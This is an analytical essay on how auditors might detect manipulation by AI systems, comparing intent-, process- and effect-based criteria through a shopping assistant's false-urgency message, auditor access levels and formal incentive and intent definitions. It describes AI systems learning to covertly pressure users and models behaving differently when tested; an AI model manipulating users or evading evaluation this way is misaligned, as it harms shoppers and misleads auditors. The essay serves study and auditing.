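# Intent-based and effect-based criteria for detecting manipulation by AI systems

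## What manipulation means and what an outside auditor can see

Manipulation is a form of influence that philosophers usually place between honest argument and coercion. Examples include guilt trips, flattery, gaslighting and much advertising, and philosophers, lawyers and regulators now apply the term to software as well. People often call an influence manipulative because of what the manipulator intended. Intent is harder to establish for an AI system, because it is far from clear what the system is trying to achieve, or whether it has goals at all. An outside auditor is even less able to find out than the company that built the system. If the auditor cannot identify the system's goals, they may be unable to apply a standard based on intent.

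A shopper looking at a coffee grinder in an online store might see this message from the store's AI assistant: "Only two left, decide today."

An intent-based criterion counts an influence as manipulation because of what the influencer aims at, or because of how little the influencer cares about the target's reasons. Under this criterion, it matters whether the store wanted to hurry the shopper past the point where she would compare prices or to spare her a disappointment. A process-based criterion counts an influence as manipulation because of how it works, for example by hiding itself or getting round the target's reasoning. If the warehouse holds two hundred grinders, the message works through a false belief. If there really are two but a delivery arrives tomorrow, it works through an urgency that the facts do not support. An effect-based criterion looks at what the influence does to the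 target's beliefs, choices or interests. It measures the change against a baseline, the situation without the message, so if the shopper was going to buy the grinder anyway, the message did not change her choice.

The answers can easily differ. Suppose a sales manager wrote the line to rush people, the stock count is false, and the shopper shrugs and closes the page. The aim and the method both look manipulative, but the message had no effect. Now suppose nobody meant to rush anyone. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024), a blog post on digital influence, describes automated A/B tests, in which software shows different designs to different visitors and keeps whichever performs best. A designer who only wanted a "good" page can end up with one that exploits its visitors. If the grinder message was selected this way, it may work by false urgency and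 sell grinders to people who did not want them, though no one had the aim that a strict intent-based criterion requires. Or suppose the count is accurate and the notice well meant, but an anxious shopper panics and buys a grinder she cannot afford. Only a test based on harm alone would classify the notice as manipulative.

The three-way division is close to one in the philosophical literature. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, sort recent theories into outcome views, process views and norm views, which tie manipulation to breaking some norm for belief, emotion or proper influence. They treat intention separately, as a requirement that could be added to any of these views. For testing, though, intention needs its own category because it requires different evidence. Testing for a norm violation generally means examining either the influencer's attitude or the method.

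### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudges

Rational persuasion gives the target reasons and leaves the choice to her, as when the assistant points out that the cheaper grinder has the longer warranty. Coercion makes the consequences of refusing so bad that no reasonable person would refuse, as when a robber demands a wallet at knifepoint. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, whose 1986 book contains one of the earliest philosophical accounts of manipulation, placed it between these two. Their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) retells, is a physician who makes it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced and could say no, but takes the drug to keep the physician's goodwill.

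Deception gives the target a false belief, as when a shop claims to have "only two left" while its warehouse is full. A lot of manipulation works this way, and some philosophers treat deception as a form of manipulation, but a person can also manipulate without lying, as a teenager may do by nagging a parent for a new phone. A nudge, as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term, steers people towards better choices by deliberately and subtly changing how the options appear. For example, a cafeteria manager might put the fruit at eye level.

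Philosophers disagree about whether nudges manipulate, and one of their arguments applies directly to shopping assistants. Defenders of nudges point out that something has to sit at eye level, so choosing what sits there cannot be manipulative. An assistant likewise has to list some product first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He cannot help bumping into other passengers, but this does not excuse him if he deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. The reply is good, but it depends on Jones's intent, since an accidental bump could also have put the rival on the platform. When an automated test has settled the order of the products, it is not obvious what corresponds to that intent.

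The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the identification question (which influences are manipulative?) from the evaluation question (when is manipulation wrong, and why?). The three criteria address only the first. An interrogator who plays on a captured terrorist's feelings to learn where she has hidden a bomb seems to manipulate her, but he also seems justified. One could merge the two questions by defining manipulation as wrongful influence, but few philosophers want to. Allen Wood has argued that words like "manipulation" are more useful in moral argument when they pick out facts that then give us reasons to condemn something. An auditor has a practical reason to agree with him. If manipulation were wrong by definition, she would have to settle the ethics of sales talk before she could report what she had found.

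### Why no definition has won

Philosophers mostly test definitions of manipulation against cases, and so far every definition has faced a counterexample. One definition says that manipulation bypasses reason. Read literally, it fits hypnosis and subliminal advertising (as people imagine them) but excludes guilt trips, because the target keeps thinking throughout. Read loosely, so that any non-rational influence counts, it includes a candidate dressing up for an interview. A definition that requires manipulation to be hidden excludes nagging. One that requires harm to the target excludes manipulating a friend for the friend's own good, and it doesn't distinguish manipulation from coercion, which also harms people. Defining manipulation as "either trickery or pressure" covers far more cases but doesn't explain why a single word should apply to both. Jongepier and Klenk also question the method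 itself, because it relies on intuitions about cases that may be peculiar to philosophers from rich Western societies.

Even people who agree on a definition of manipulation can disagree about whether a particular case meets it. In her chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), the philosopher Anne Barnhill discusses Barack Obama's 2012 election campaign, which built a database of voters it might win over, recorded which issues each of them cared about, and sent them Obama's positions on those issues. Barnhill supposes that every message was true and informative. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, this is not psychological manipulation, because the messages worked through the voters' understanding. On Sunstein's account, the question is whether the messages sufficiently engaged the voters' capacity for reflection. One could argue that they didn't, because the selection of policies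 was skewed, or that they did, because voters spent a few seconds of scarce attention on what mattered most to them. On Robert Noggle's account, the answer depends on how broadly informed a voter ought to be. The same disagreements would arise over an assistant that mentions only the true facts most likely to sell a grinder to a particular shopper.

Some philosophers conclude that manipulation cannot be defined. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" is associated with a loose set of features, including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses, none of which is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen develops this idea in a 2025 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats manipulation as a cluster concept, meaning that an influence counts as manipulation to the degree that it resembles the clear cases, with no sharp cutoff.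 The metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism unites the cluster. The features that make the metaphor apt include an intention to influence someone in that way, the exploitation of psychological vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the target, and a departure from what people would expect in the situation.

Cohen's list contains an aim, several facts about method and an effect. If he is right, the intent-based, process-based and effect-based criteria each measure part of the same cluster and are compatible. A system can then score high on one and low on another without anyone having made a mistake. This is harder for a regulator to accept than for a philosopher, because a regulator eventually has to decide yes or no. Cardiff University's post makes a similar complaint about theories that offer a list of alternative features. A list can place conflicting demands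 on a designer, since a measure that makes an influence more transparent may conflict with one that prevents harm. And if two cases on the list have nothing in common, it is hard to see why both should attract the same ban. The post concludes that philosophers should keep looking for a single criterion.

Barnhill instead recommends that we stop arguing over what counts as manipulation. She doubts that philosophers will converge, and she thinks little of practical importance depends on the answer. She also warns that if the best theory says manipulation must be hidden, then an advertisement that openly stokes racist fear is not manipulation and may drop out of the inquiry on a technicality, which she calls "a kind of practical ethics malpractice." She advises asking which feature of the influence provoked the charge, and then whether that feature is a problem in the setting at hand. The influence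 might be covert, contain false claims, mislead without them, play on a weakness, or fail to engage people in deliberation where the situation calls for it.

In the grinder example, this approach produces findings that an auditor could record and a store could contest: the stock count was false, the deadline had no basis, and the line appeared mainly to shoppers who had mentioned being short of time. It also gives less weight to intent, since nearly all the questions on Barnhill's list concern how the influence works and none is directly about what the influencer wanted. Auditors can't rely on her advice alone when they work under a law or company policy that prohibits "manipulation", because they have to apply that text's definition, however unsatisfactory. Even then, a report that identifies the specific feature of the influence is more useful than one that only calls it manipulative.

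### The auditor and three levels of access

Here, an external auditor is a regulator, researcher or contracted evaluator who judges a system without having built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the phrase "frontier AI auditing" for third-party work based on deep, secure access to non-public information, and acknowledges that such auditing does not yet exist. In practice, auditors' access varies widely, and three levels of access matter for manipulation.

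An auditor with output-only access can read what the system has written but cannot query it. For example, a consumer-protection official may have only a folder of complaints, each containing a screenshot of the message "Only two left, decide today" from a store's AI assistant. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI incidents, describes the typical investigator with the least access as a regulator or response team that arrives after the fact and depends on the model's owner for anything deeper. The official can compare the screenshots with one another, and can check the count if the store hands over its inventory, but cannot learn what the assistant would have shown a different shopper. Visiting the store's website won't always help, because companies change their systems frequently, and the assistant running in October may not be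 the one that produced the message in March.

Query access also lets the auditor choose the inputs and so run controlled comparisons. A university researcher with an ordinary customer account has this access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) puts outside researchers and civil-society groups at this level. The researcher can ask about the same grinder two hundred times, posing as a hurried shopper in half the conversations and a patient one in the rest, and count how often the deadline appears. Writers on auditing do not usually separate query access from output-only access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "black-box access" for the ability to query a model and observe its outputs. This report separates them because the researcher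 can change one thing while holding the rest fixed, which the official cannot do with his folder of outputs.

Query access also has weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues warn that usage limits may leave evaluators with samples that are too small if they have only the commercial version of a model. A more troubling problem is that the system may behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use. So if an auditor poses as a shopper and finds no manipulation in two hundred conversations, that is weaker evidence about how the system treats real shoppers than it appears.

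Internal access extends to the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its activations (the intermediate computations behind a given output), the training data or the design records. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) separates access to weights and activations from access to code, documentation, data and internal test results. For the grinder message, the second kind might well be more revealing, because the store may have given the model a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that tells it to mention scarcity whenever a shopper hesitates. A store that rents its model from another company would have that prompt and the conversation logs without having seen the weights.

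Realistically, the only outsiders with internal access are contracted evaluators under confidentiality agreements and government institutes, and there are few of either. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had only black-box access as of December 2025, while a small number of collaborations with government institutes had tried deeper access, such as to internal documents or the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Vadlamani and colleagues describe regulators as having partial or full access to a system's internals, but the regulator in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* has only inputs and outputs. The accounts probably differ because some regulators can compel a company to open its files and others cannot, which is a reason to define access by what an auditor can obtain rather than by the auditor's position.

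More access to the system helps with some of the three questions about the message more than others. The text partly shows how the message works on a reader, and a stock record can expose a false count. Finding out what the shopper did requires the store's sales data or an experiment with real people, because an auditor could study every weight in the model without learning it. The purpose of the message is harder to establish. A system prompt with an instruction to claim false scarcity would be strong evidence of what the store wanted. But if there is no such instruction, and the wording survived only because it sold grinders, an auditor could have the weights, the logs and the design records and still not know whether there was an aim.

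## Definitions that rest on the manipulator's aim

Philosophers who define manipulation by the manipulator's aim disagree about what the manipulator must know or want. Some require a schemer who knows that the reasons he gives are bad. Others require only someone who wants a result and doesn't much care how he gets it. The difference matters when an AI shopping assistant writes "Only two left, decide today", because the assistant may not be capable of scheming.

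### From scheming to carelessness

The most influential account, the philosopher Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), describes the manipulator as adjusting the target's psychological "levers", which are her beliefs, desires and emotions. Each lever has an ideal setting. A belief should be true, and she should attend to it only if it is relevant. A desire should match what she thinks she has most reason to do. An emotion should fit the facts and draw her attention to what is most important. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move a lever away from its ideal setting, or further away if it is not already there.

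This covers more than lying. Hansel sulks because Gretel wants Lebanese food, although they take turns choosing restaurants and he chose last time. His sulking doesn't mislead Gretel, but he is trying to make her give his preference more weight than their agreement allows. In another case, Jack and his partner Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds her that her employer may be about to lay people off. The threat to her job is real but has nothing to do with the holidays, and he brings it up because she will be easier to bully if she is anxious.

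According to the abstract of *Manipulative Actions*, a manipulator tries to give the victim mental states that are faulty "as the manipulator sees it", so the ideals that count are the manipulator's own. Lying is similar, since a person who believes the false thing he says is only mistaken. A sales manager who writes "decide today" while believing the shopper has all week therefore acts manipulatively, even if the last two grinders are in fact about to sell. If a clerk writes the same line because he misread the stock sheet, he is not being manipulative.

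Claudia Mills's 1995 definition requires slightly more. Her manipulator presents bad reasons as good ones and knows that they are bad, so he must have assessed his own argument. He uses a bad reason anyway if it will have the effect he wants, because reasons interest him "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers" (Mills, quoted in Noggle 2021, *Manipulation in Politics*).

Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield define manipulation by concealment rather than by a judgement about reasons. Belohrad argued in 2019 that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from his real ones. In 2020, Whitfield defined manipulation as an intentional attempt to make someone want or do something other than what the influencer thinks she already wants, using methods that obscure his intentions and let him deny them. Such a manipulator can believe his arguments are excellent, but he needs some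 idea of how he appears to the target. The store's assistant would qualify if it posed as a neutral adviser while trying to sell off excess stock, roughly as some human salespeople do.

Marcia Baron's account of the manipulator's state of mind is less demanding. In 2003 she described manipulativeness as the vice of trying to influence other people too much or in the wrong ways. The opposite vice is trying to influence them too little, as when a host says nothing while a drunk guest sets off to drive home. In 2014 she described the manipulator's *mens rea*, the criminal law term for a guilty mind, as a combination of intent and recklessness. He intends to get the other person to do what he wants, and he is reckless about how he does it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron adds that he need not be aware of this intention.

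Michael Klenk's definition requires even less. Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021) defines manipulation as careless influence. *Interpersonal Manipulation* explains that the influencer is careless in the sense that he chooses a method because it works, without regard to whether it shows the target a reason to do what he wants. Showing someone a reason, in this sense, means making her more likely to act on reasons because she recognises them. An argument, a photograph or a display of feeling can all do this. Klenk compares the manipulator to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who, unlike the liar, does not care whether what he says is true. The word "careless" misled people by making manipulators sound lazy, when many plan meticulously, so Klenk uses "indifference" instead in *Rethinking Manipulation*.

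Klenk tests for this attitude with a counterfactual. An influencer who cares would have chosen a different method if the one she used had not revealed reasons. In one of his examples, a politician discovers that voters care about the environment, gives them good arguments for protecting it and wins office, though she doesn't care about the environment herself. Her audience believes nothing false and feels nothing inappropriate, so on Noggle's definition she has not manipulated anyone. Klenk thinks she has, because she would have been content with bad arguments if they had won as many votes. Many readers will hesitate over that verdict, since a sincere politician could have given the same speech and no one could tell the two apart from the text alone.

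Klenk's formal statement has a second condition, that the chosen method would in fact reveal reasons, and anyone who fails either condition manipulates. This changes the account more than he seems to notice. Someone who takes every care and still picks a method that reveals no reasons fails the second condition, yet it is odd to call her negligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines manipulation on his view only by disregard for whether the method reveals reasons, which is the more plausible version.

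### What an aim adds

The best reason to define manipulation partly by the influencer's aim is that things often affect people by accident. "Manipulative Machines" (2022), by Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson, a chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, gives two cases. Jane, who has been superstitious about cracks in the pavement since childhood, mistakes a straight streak of mud for a crack, feels unwarranted fear and breaks her stride. Daniel, who has left a relationship built on heavy drinking, sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and wants to buy alcohol. Jane's beliefs and Daniel's desires fall short of their ideals, but neither the mud nor the stranger manipulated anyone. A definition that mentions only the kind of influence has trouble excluding such cases, whereas requiring an aim rules them out.

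The argument is weaker than it looks, because an influence can be unintended without being accidental. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a post on Cardiff University's blog, mentions recommender systems and generative AI in this context. A grinder message that survived a hundred A/B tests is on the page because it performed well in them, even if nobody meant anything by it.

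Definitions based on aim can also count failed attempts as manipulative. In one of Noggle's cases, Satan tempts Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, by suggesting that he could turn the stones into bread. Christ does not eat, but Satan still acted manipulatively, because Noggle defines manipulative action as an attempt. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence, say that strictly speaking a manipulator succeeds only when the target is unaware of what he is doing. Klenk points out that on their view the Trojan horse would have been only an attempt if the Trojans had seen through it. An auditor will want to object to a trick before anyone falls for it, but she can do that without identifying the manipulator's aim. A false stock count is false whether or not a shopper believes it, so failed attempts are a problem for effect-based criteria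 but much less of one for process-based criteria.

Another argument for defining manipulation by the manipulator's aim appeals to blame. A shopper who buys in a hurry because a clerk misread the stock sheet loses the same money as one who buys because a manager invented the number, but only the second can complain that someone tried to lead her astray. Noggle holds that this attempt is wrong because it fails to respect her as a moral and rational agent. The difference between the shoppers is real, but it doesn't show that manipulation requires a plan, because people also blame carelessness, such as texting while driving. Blame therefore supports Baron's and Klenk's accounts about as well as it supports Noggle's and Mills's.

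### Zealots, habits and nagging

Suppose a salesman believes a leaflet claiming that coffee from steel grinders causes cancer, and he frightens shoppers into buying ceramic grinders instead. He thinks the fear is appropriate and the argument sound. Under Noggle's and Mills's definitions, he is not a manipulator, even though his customers are as misled as they would be if he had lied to them.

One could accept that the salesman isn't a manipulator, just as a man who sincerely repeats a falsehood isn't a liar, although whoever wrote the leaflet may be a manipulator. Jason Hanna would instead ask whether the mental states that an influencer induces are in fact faulty, whatever the influencer thinks of them. This test counts the salesman as a manipulator, but someone must then establish which emotions are appropriate and which facts are relevant. Noggle doubted in 1996 that anyone has a procedure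 for settling relevance, and he remarked that the lack of one had plagued people working on artificial intelligence for some time. Anne Barnhill thinks that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose standards count.

Read as requiring only disregard for whether one gives people reasons, Klenk's account counts some zealots as manipulators but not others. A salesman might sell grinders by frightening customers with a forged leaflet he believes is real. If he stops when he learns of the forgery, he cared whether he was giving people reasons and was mistaken. If he carries on because the fear sells grinders, he was probably indifferent before he knew.

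Habitual manipulation is a bigger problem for accounts that require complex intentions, such as Noggle's and Mills's. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her too little attention. The presents make them feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Neal, a character in David Foster Wallace's story "Good Old Neon", tries hard not to manipulate people but can't help it. Small children manipulate before they can form such intentions, and psychiatric writers treat manipulativeness as part of certain personality disorders. It would be strange to conclude that these people are incapable of manipulation.

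A defender of the aim requirement can deny that Joan manipulates, or can say that her aim is unconscious. Manne leans towards an unconscious motive of some sort, and thinks that without one Joan's actions would not be manipulative, however her relatives felt about them. An unconscious aim saves the requirement, but Joan can't report it, so an observer has to infer it from her behaviour. Her presents are too large, they go to the relatives who neglect her, and they produce guilt. If that is enough evidence to attribute an aim to Joan, it is hard to say why the same kind of evidence could never be enough to attribute one to a machine.

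Nagging is a counterexample to Belohrad and Whitfield, because a child who asks for ice cream eleven times is hiding nothing. Whitfield sometimes makes the weaker claim that a manipulator needs only plausible deniability, but Noggle asks to whom the denial must be plausible, and how plausible. He also observes that anyone who plans something objectionable, such as a car thief, has a reason to hide it, so hiding can't be what makes an act manipulative.

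Open pressure is also a problem for Noggle's own 1996 definition. In one of Klenk's examples, Mark, a horrible cook, tells his wife Carola to eat the food he has made or he will hurt himself. Carola need not believe anything false, and her alarm is appropriate if he means it, so it is hard to identify an ideal that Mark wants her to fall short of. In 2025 Noggle argued that a person who gives in to pressure makes a different kind of mistake. Klenk can easily count the case as manipulation, since Mark says whatever will get Carola to eat, but he has difficulty distinguishing it from coercion. He holds that coercers do care about reasons, because a threat works only if it gives the victim a good reason to comply, and Mark's threat appears to give Carola such a reason.

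### Systems that may have no aims

On the demanding accounts, the store's assistant manipulates only if it can judge a reason to be bad or deliberately present a false appearance. Philosophers have not settled whether a machine can do either, and auditors have to assess systems before they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several possible responses. One can say that manipulation needs no intention, or that it does and machines therefore don't manipulate. One can also say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, say that their influence is only "manipulation-like", or consider the intentions of the people who built them.

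Pepp and colleagues first look for a condition that would exclude the mud without deciding whether machines have intentions. They propose that a behaviour or feature counts as manipulation only if its tendency to influence people in the relevant way helps to explain why it occurs. The mud fails this condition because its tendency to frighten people does not explain why it looks like a crack. Joan's presents meet it because she gives them partly for their power to induce guilt, whatever she tells herself. Facebook's advertising algorithm also meets it, since it picks an advertisement because the user is likely to click on it, and she is likely to click because of how the advertisement affects her attitudes. The A/B-tested grinder message is on the page because it sells, so it meets the condition if it sells by hurrying people.

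So a history of selection can separate manipulation from accident, and the need to do that was the strongest argument for requiring an aim. Requiring such a history isn't enough by itself, because an honest notice about a longer warranty may also survive selection through its effect on shoppers. Pepp and colleagues therefore combine the condition with an account of what is wrong with the influence, such as Barnhill's, on which manipulation makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideals in ways that typically don't serve her. The condition also does little to explain blame, since a shopper can sensibly resent the people who set up a selection process but not the process itself.

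One can also concede that machines never manipulate, strictly speaking, but keep using the word because it is useful, just as people say that a thermometer "tells" them the temperature. Calling an algorithm manipulative might help people predict its behavior or work out who is responsible for the harm. Pepp and colleagues allow that the word might equally confuse them.

Pepp and colleagues find most promise in what the philosopher Sally Haslanger calls an ameliorative project, which starts from what a concept is for. If people want the concept of manipulation in order to find and prevent harmful influence, they should care most about sources that produce it repeatedly, rather than individual cases. Requiring intentions would also force lawmakers to make fallible but legally binding judgements about inner states. Pepp and colleagues therefore favour a concept that does not require them. This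 is a good argument for anyone drafting a new rule, but it is less helpful to an auditor who has to apply an existing one, because it concerns what the word ought to mean.

Interpretationists still define manipulation by the manipulator's aim, but they change what it takes to have one. On their view, a system has whatever aims best explain and predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, the best-known defender of this approach, used the example of a chess computer. A person playing against it does better to assume that it wants to win and will find good moves than to trace its circuits. Interpretationists do not regard this as pretence, because they think there is no further fact, for people or computers, about whether a system really wants something.

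Suppose the assistant mentions the deadline only when a shopper hesitates, tries flattery if the deadline fails, and drops both once she has paid. An interpretationist can say that it aims to make the sale, on much the same evidence that supports attributing an unconscious motive to Joan. They would not attribute that aim to a banner that shows "Only two left" to everybody, because "it always shows that" predicts its behaviour well enough. Critics object that on this view even a thermostat wants the room to be warm. Some interpretationists accept that it does, in a very thin sense of "wants", and others reply that an aim has to explain something that a simpler mechanical description leaves out.

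The content of the aim is a bigger problem for an auditor than the thermostat. An aim to sell is not enough for Noggle, whose manipulator must be trying to produce a *faulty* belief or emotion. Klenk notes that even for people it is unclear whether the manipulator has to aim at the fault or merely at a particular state that happens to be faulty. The assistant's behaviour fits "it is trying to sell grinders", "it is trying to create unwarranted hurry" and perhaps "it writes what a pushy salesman would write". These descriptions imply different behaviour only in special situations, for example with a shopper whom an honest reason would persuade just as quickly, and nobody may have examined those situations. Computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of intent that make such comparisons exact. Baron's and Klenk's definitions are easier to satisfy, because an aim to sell meets their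 requirement for an aim and the remaining conditions concern how the influencer pursues it.

### Asking the developer

Either the assistant or the people behind it could be accused of carelessness, but the charge against the assistant is close to trivial. Pepp and colleagues remark in a note that even a rock displays an absence of concern for people as agents, and that this absence counts as *insufficient* concern only where something requires more. If the assistant has no mind, it doesn't care whether it shows shoppers reasons, even when it gives its best advice.

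However, a person at the store decided to keep whichever message sold most, and Klenk's counterfactual applies to that decision without any theory of machine minds. The test is whether the store would have chosen a different message if this one had given shoppers no reason to buy today. A store that looked only at sales figures would not have, because the same message would have won whether the urgency was real or invented. A store that checked each variant against its inventory, rejected those with invented deadlines and accepted the lost sales would have chosen differently, even if it wanted nothing except profit. Similarly, in Klenk's own example, a marketer who puts up a poster describing the actual benefits of a new medicine need not care about the goals of everyone who walks past.

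The older definitions are awkward to apply to an organisation. Noggle raises the problem for campaign advertisements, which may be the work of dozens of people. It is unclear whether all of them must think the reasons bad, or most of them, or only the one who made the final decision. The grinder message involved the engineers who trained the model, the manager who wrote its instructions and the analyst who ran the test. Perhaps none of them ever read the line, so none can have thought its reason a bad one, though all of them may have failed to care whether it was. Under a strict intent requirement, a company would benefit from dividing up its work so that caring is nobody's job.

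Klenk expects his criterion to be easier to assess than an intention, because an investigator could model what the influencer would have chosen if a method that reveals reasons had been available. He leaves building such a model to later work. His criterion also sets no threshold for how much care is enough. A store that tested its messages for false stock counts but overlooked the invented deadlines was not indifferent, though it may have been sloppy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related option that does set a threshold: an algorithm is manipulative when its designer did not take sufficient care to keep it from influencing users manipulatively. But a designer can guard against manipulative influence only if someone has already said which influences are manipulative, so this version depends on a process-based or effect-based criterion. Klenk's criterion avoids that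 dependence if he can say clearly what it means to reveal a reason, which he lists among the open questions.

Several companies may also have been careless. The firm that trained the model may never have heard of the store, and the store may have assumed that a commercial model would not invent deadlines. Each can say that the other should have checked, and an official who has only a screenshot of the message can't tell whether either did.

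## How intent can be defined for a machine

The assistant may have learned to rush people with messages like "Only two left, decide today", even if nobody at the store or the developer intended it to. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) focuses on manipulation that a system learns without its designers intending it, and describes it along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

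Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour brings it more reward, or less loss, during training. It has an *intent* to perform the behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect some objective. Either could stand in for an aim when the influencer is a machine. *Covertness*, a process-based criterion, is the extent to which the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. They explain *harm*, an effect-based criterion, mainly by comparing how someone fares with how she would have fared otherwise. They add that they are not making claims about machine minds, and that designers remain responsible for what they build.

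They suspect that manipulation has to be covert. If a shopper knows about an influence and agrees to it, they call it persuasion, and if she knows and doesn't agree, they call it coercion. The nagging child, who hides nothing and coerces nobody, is a counterexample to this too. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023), which applies the first three axes to European law, treats covertness as a useful but fallible sign of manipulation.

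The argument for keeping intent in the definition is that, without it, the definition would include messages a system is only trying out as it learns by trial and error. Suppose the assistant, early in its training on live customers, picks messages at random and sends one shopper the line about two grinders. She doesn't notice the pressure and buys a grinder she doesn't need. The message was covert and harmful, and it earned reward, so a definition built from the other three axes counts it as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues find that definition too inclusive, because the system pressured her by accident and doesn't do so consistently.

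The example doesn't fully support the conclusion drawn from it. If the problem is that the system doesn't keep sending the message, an auditor could check how often it appears. Frequency and intent give different results only when a system repeats something without planning it, as an assistant might if it had learned its phrases from pushy salesmen's emails. Carroll and colleagues also have a reason to hesitate about intent. Researchers don't agree on how to measure it in a machine or on how much of it is enough, so a developer who wants less manipulation can't easily use it as a target.

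### Tracing an incentive

Incentives are easier to define because they depend on how people set up the training. A causal influence diagram shows that set-up. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use separate kinds of node for the system's decision, facts about the world, and utility, meaning whatever the training rewards. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second, and no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. Arrows into the decision show what the system can observe when it chooses.

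In the grinder example, the assistant chooses which of two messages to send. One arrow runs from the message to how hurried the shopper feels, another from her hurry to whether she buys, and a third from the purchase to the reward. Suppose a sale is worth 1 and a plain message with the price and the warranty sells a grinder with probability 0.30. Suppose also that the urgent message raises the probability to 0.45, purely by hurrying the shopper, but the store deducts 0.05 each time the assistant sends it. On average the urgent message is worth 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40 and the plain one 0.30, so a system that maximises its reward sends the urgent one.

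Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable, which exists when the system can affect its reward through that variable. To test for it, we keep the best decision but give the variable the value that a different decision would have produced. The incentive exists if this changes the expected reward under every optimal strategy. In the example, we keep the urgent message and its charge, but make the shopper only as hurried as the plain message would have made her. The assistant's expected reward falls from 0.40 to 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, so it has an incentive to control her hurry.

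They also prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. Checking the arrows is therefore enough to rule the incentive out when there is no such path. Finding a path shows only that the incentive is possible, because the arrows would be the same whether hurry raised sales by a third or by almost nothing. The method also requires knowing what causes what, which is often easy for the parts of the set-up that engineers chose but harder for a shopper's state of mind.

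Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender rewarded for clicks. The posts it shows affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect her clicks, so it might get more clicks by making her more emotional and therefore more predictable. They suggest instead rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of her original preferences, so that changing her opinions would not increase its reward. A store could do the same with predicted sales, but then an assistant would get no reward for changing a shopper's mind by truthfully explaining the warranty. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it had no incentive to change what students believe.

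An incentive to influence people is not sufficient for manipulation, since the influence may be honest. The system may also never act on the incentive, because it had too little data or training, or because it settled early on a strategy that small changes couldn't improve. An incentive is not necessary either. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with random initial settings could, with a tiny probability, show any degree of manipulative behavior.

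Imitation is a more realistic case. A language model first learns to predict text, some of it written by people who were manipulating others. Copying them lowers the model's loss, which is an incentive in Carroll and colleagues' broad sense. But that training involves no shopper, so no path runs through one. An assistant could therefore hurry shoppers without having had an instrumental control incentive to do so. Even so, Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to account for a significant part of the manipulation systems learn in practice.

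### Three definitions of intent

Intent depends on why an agent follows its strategy, whereas an incentive depends on what the best strategy would gain. The most careful attempts to define intent use counterfactuals.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intent separately for actions, variables and outcomes. An agent intends an action if it performs the action, could have done something else, and expects no alternative to turn out better. It intends to affect a variable if some alternative would be at least as good were the variable guaranteed to end up as it would under the chosen action. When several variables together are the reason for the action, the definition uses the smallest set that meets this condition. The agent intends a particular outcome if it intends to affect the variable, thinks the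 outcome possible, and prefers no other possible value of the variable. For example, a surgeon whose patient dies during a risky cancer operation intended to operate and to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

Applying this requires the agent's probabilities for how the world works, its utility function, and a *reference set* of alternatives to compare the action with. The reference set is partly a matter of choice. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay that his parents would have preferred. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right. Two auditors could disagree about the grinder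 message in the same way if one compared it with the plain message and the other with saying nothing.

In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) starts from criminal law. An algorithm directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, estimates that its action can cause the result, and aims at it. The result need not be likely, so an assassin who fires from very far away and happens to hit still intended to kill. Necessary means are also intended, so a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption intended to corrupt an official. Ashton doubts that a system intends the results of its exploratory actions, because it performs them to find out what the results are.

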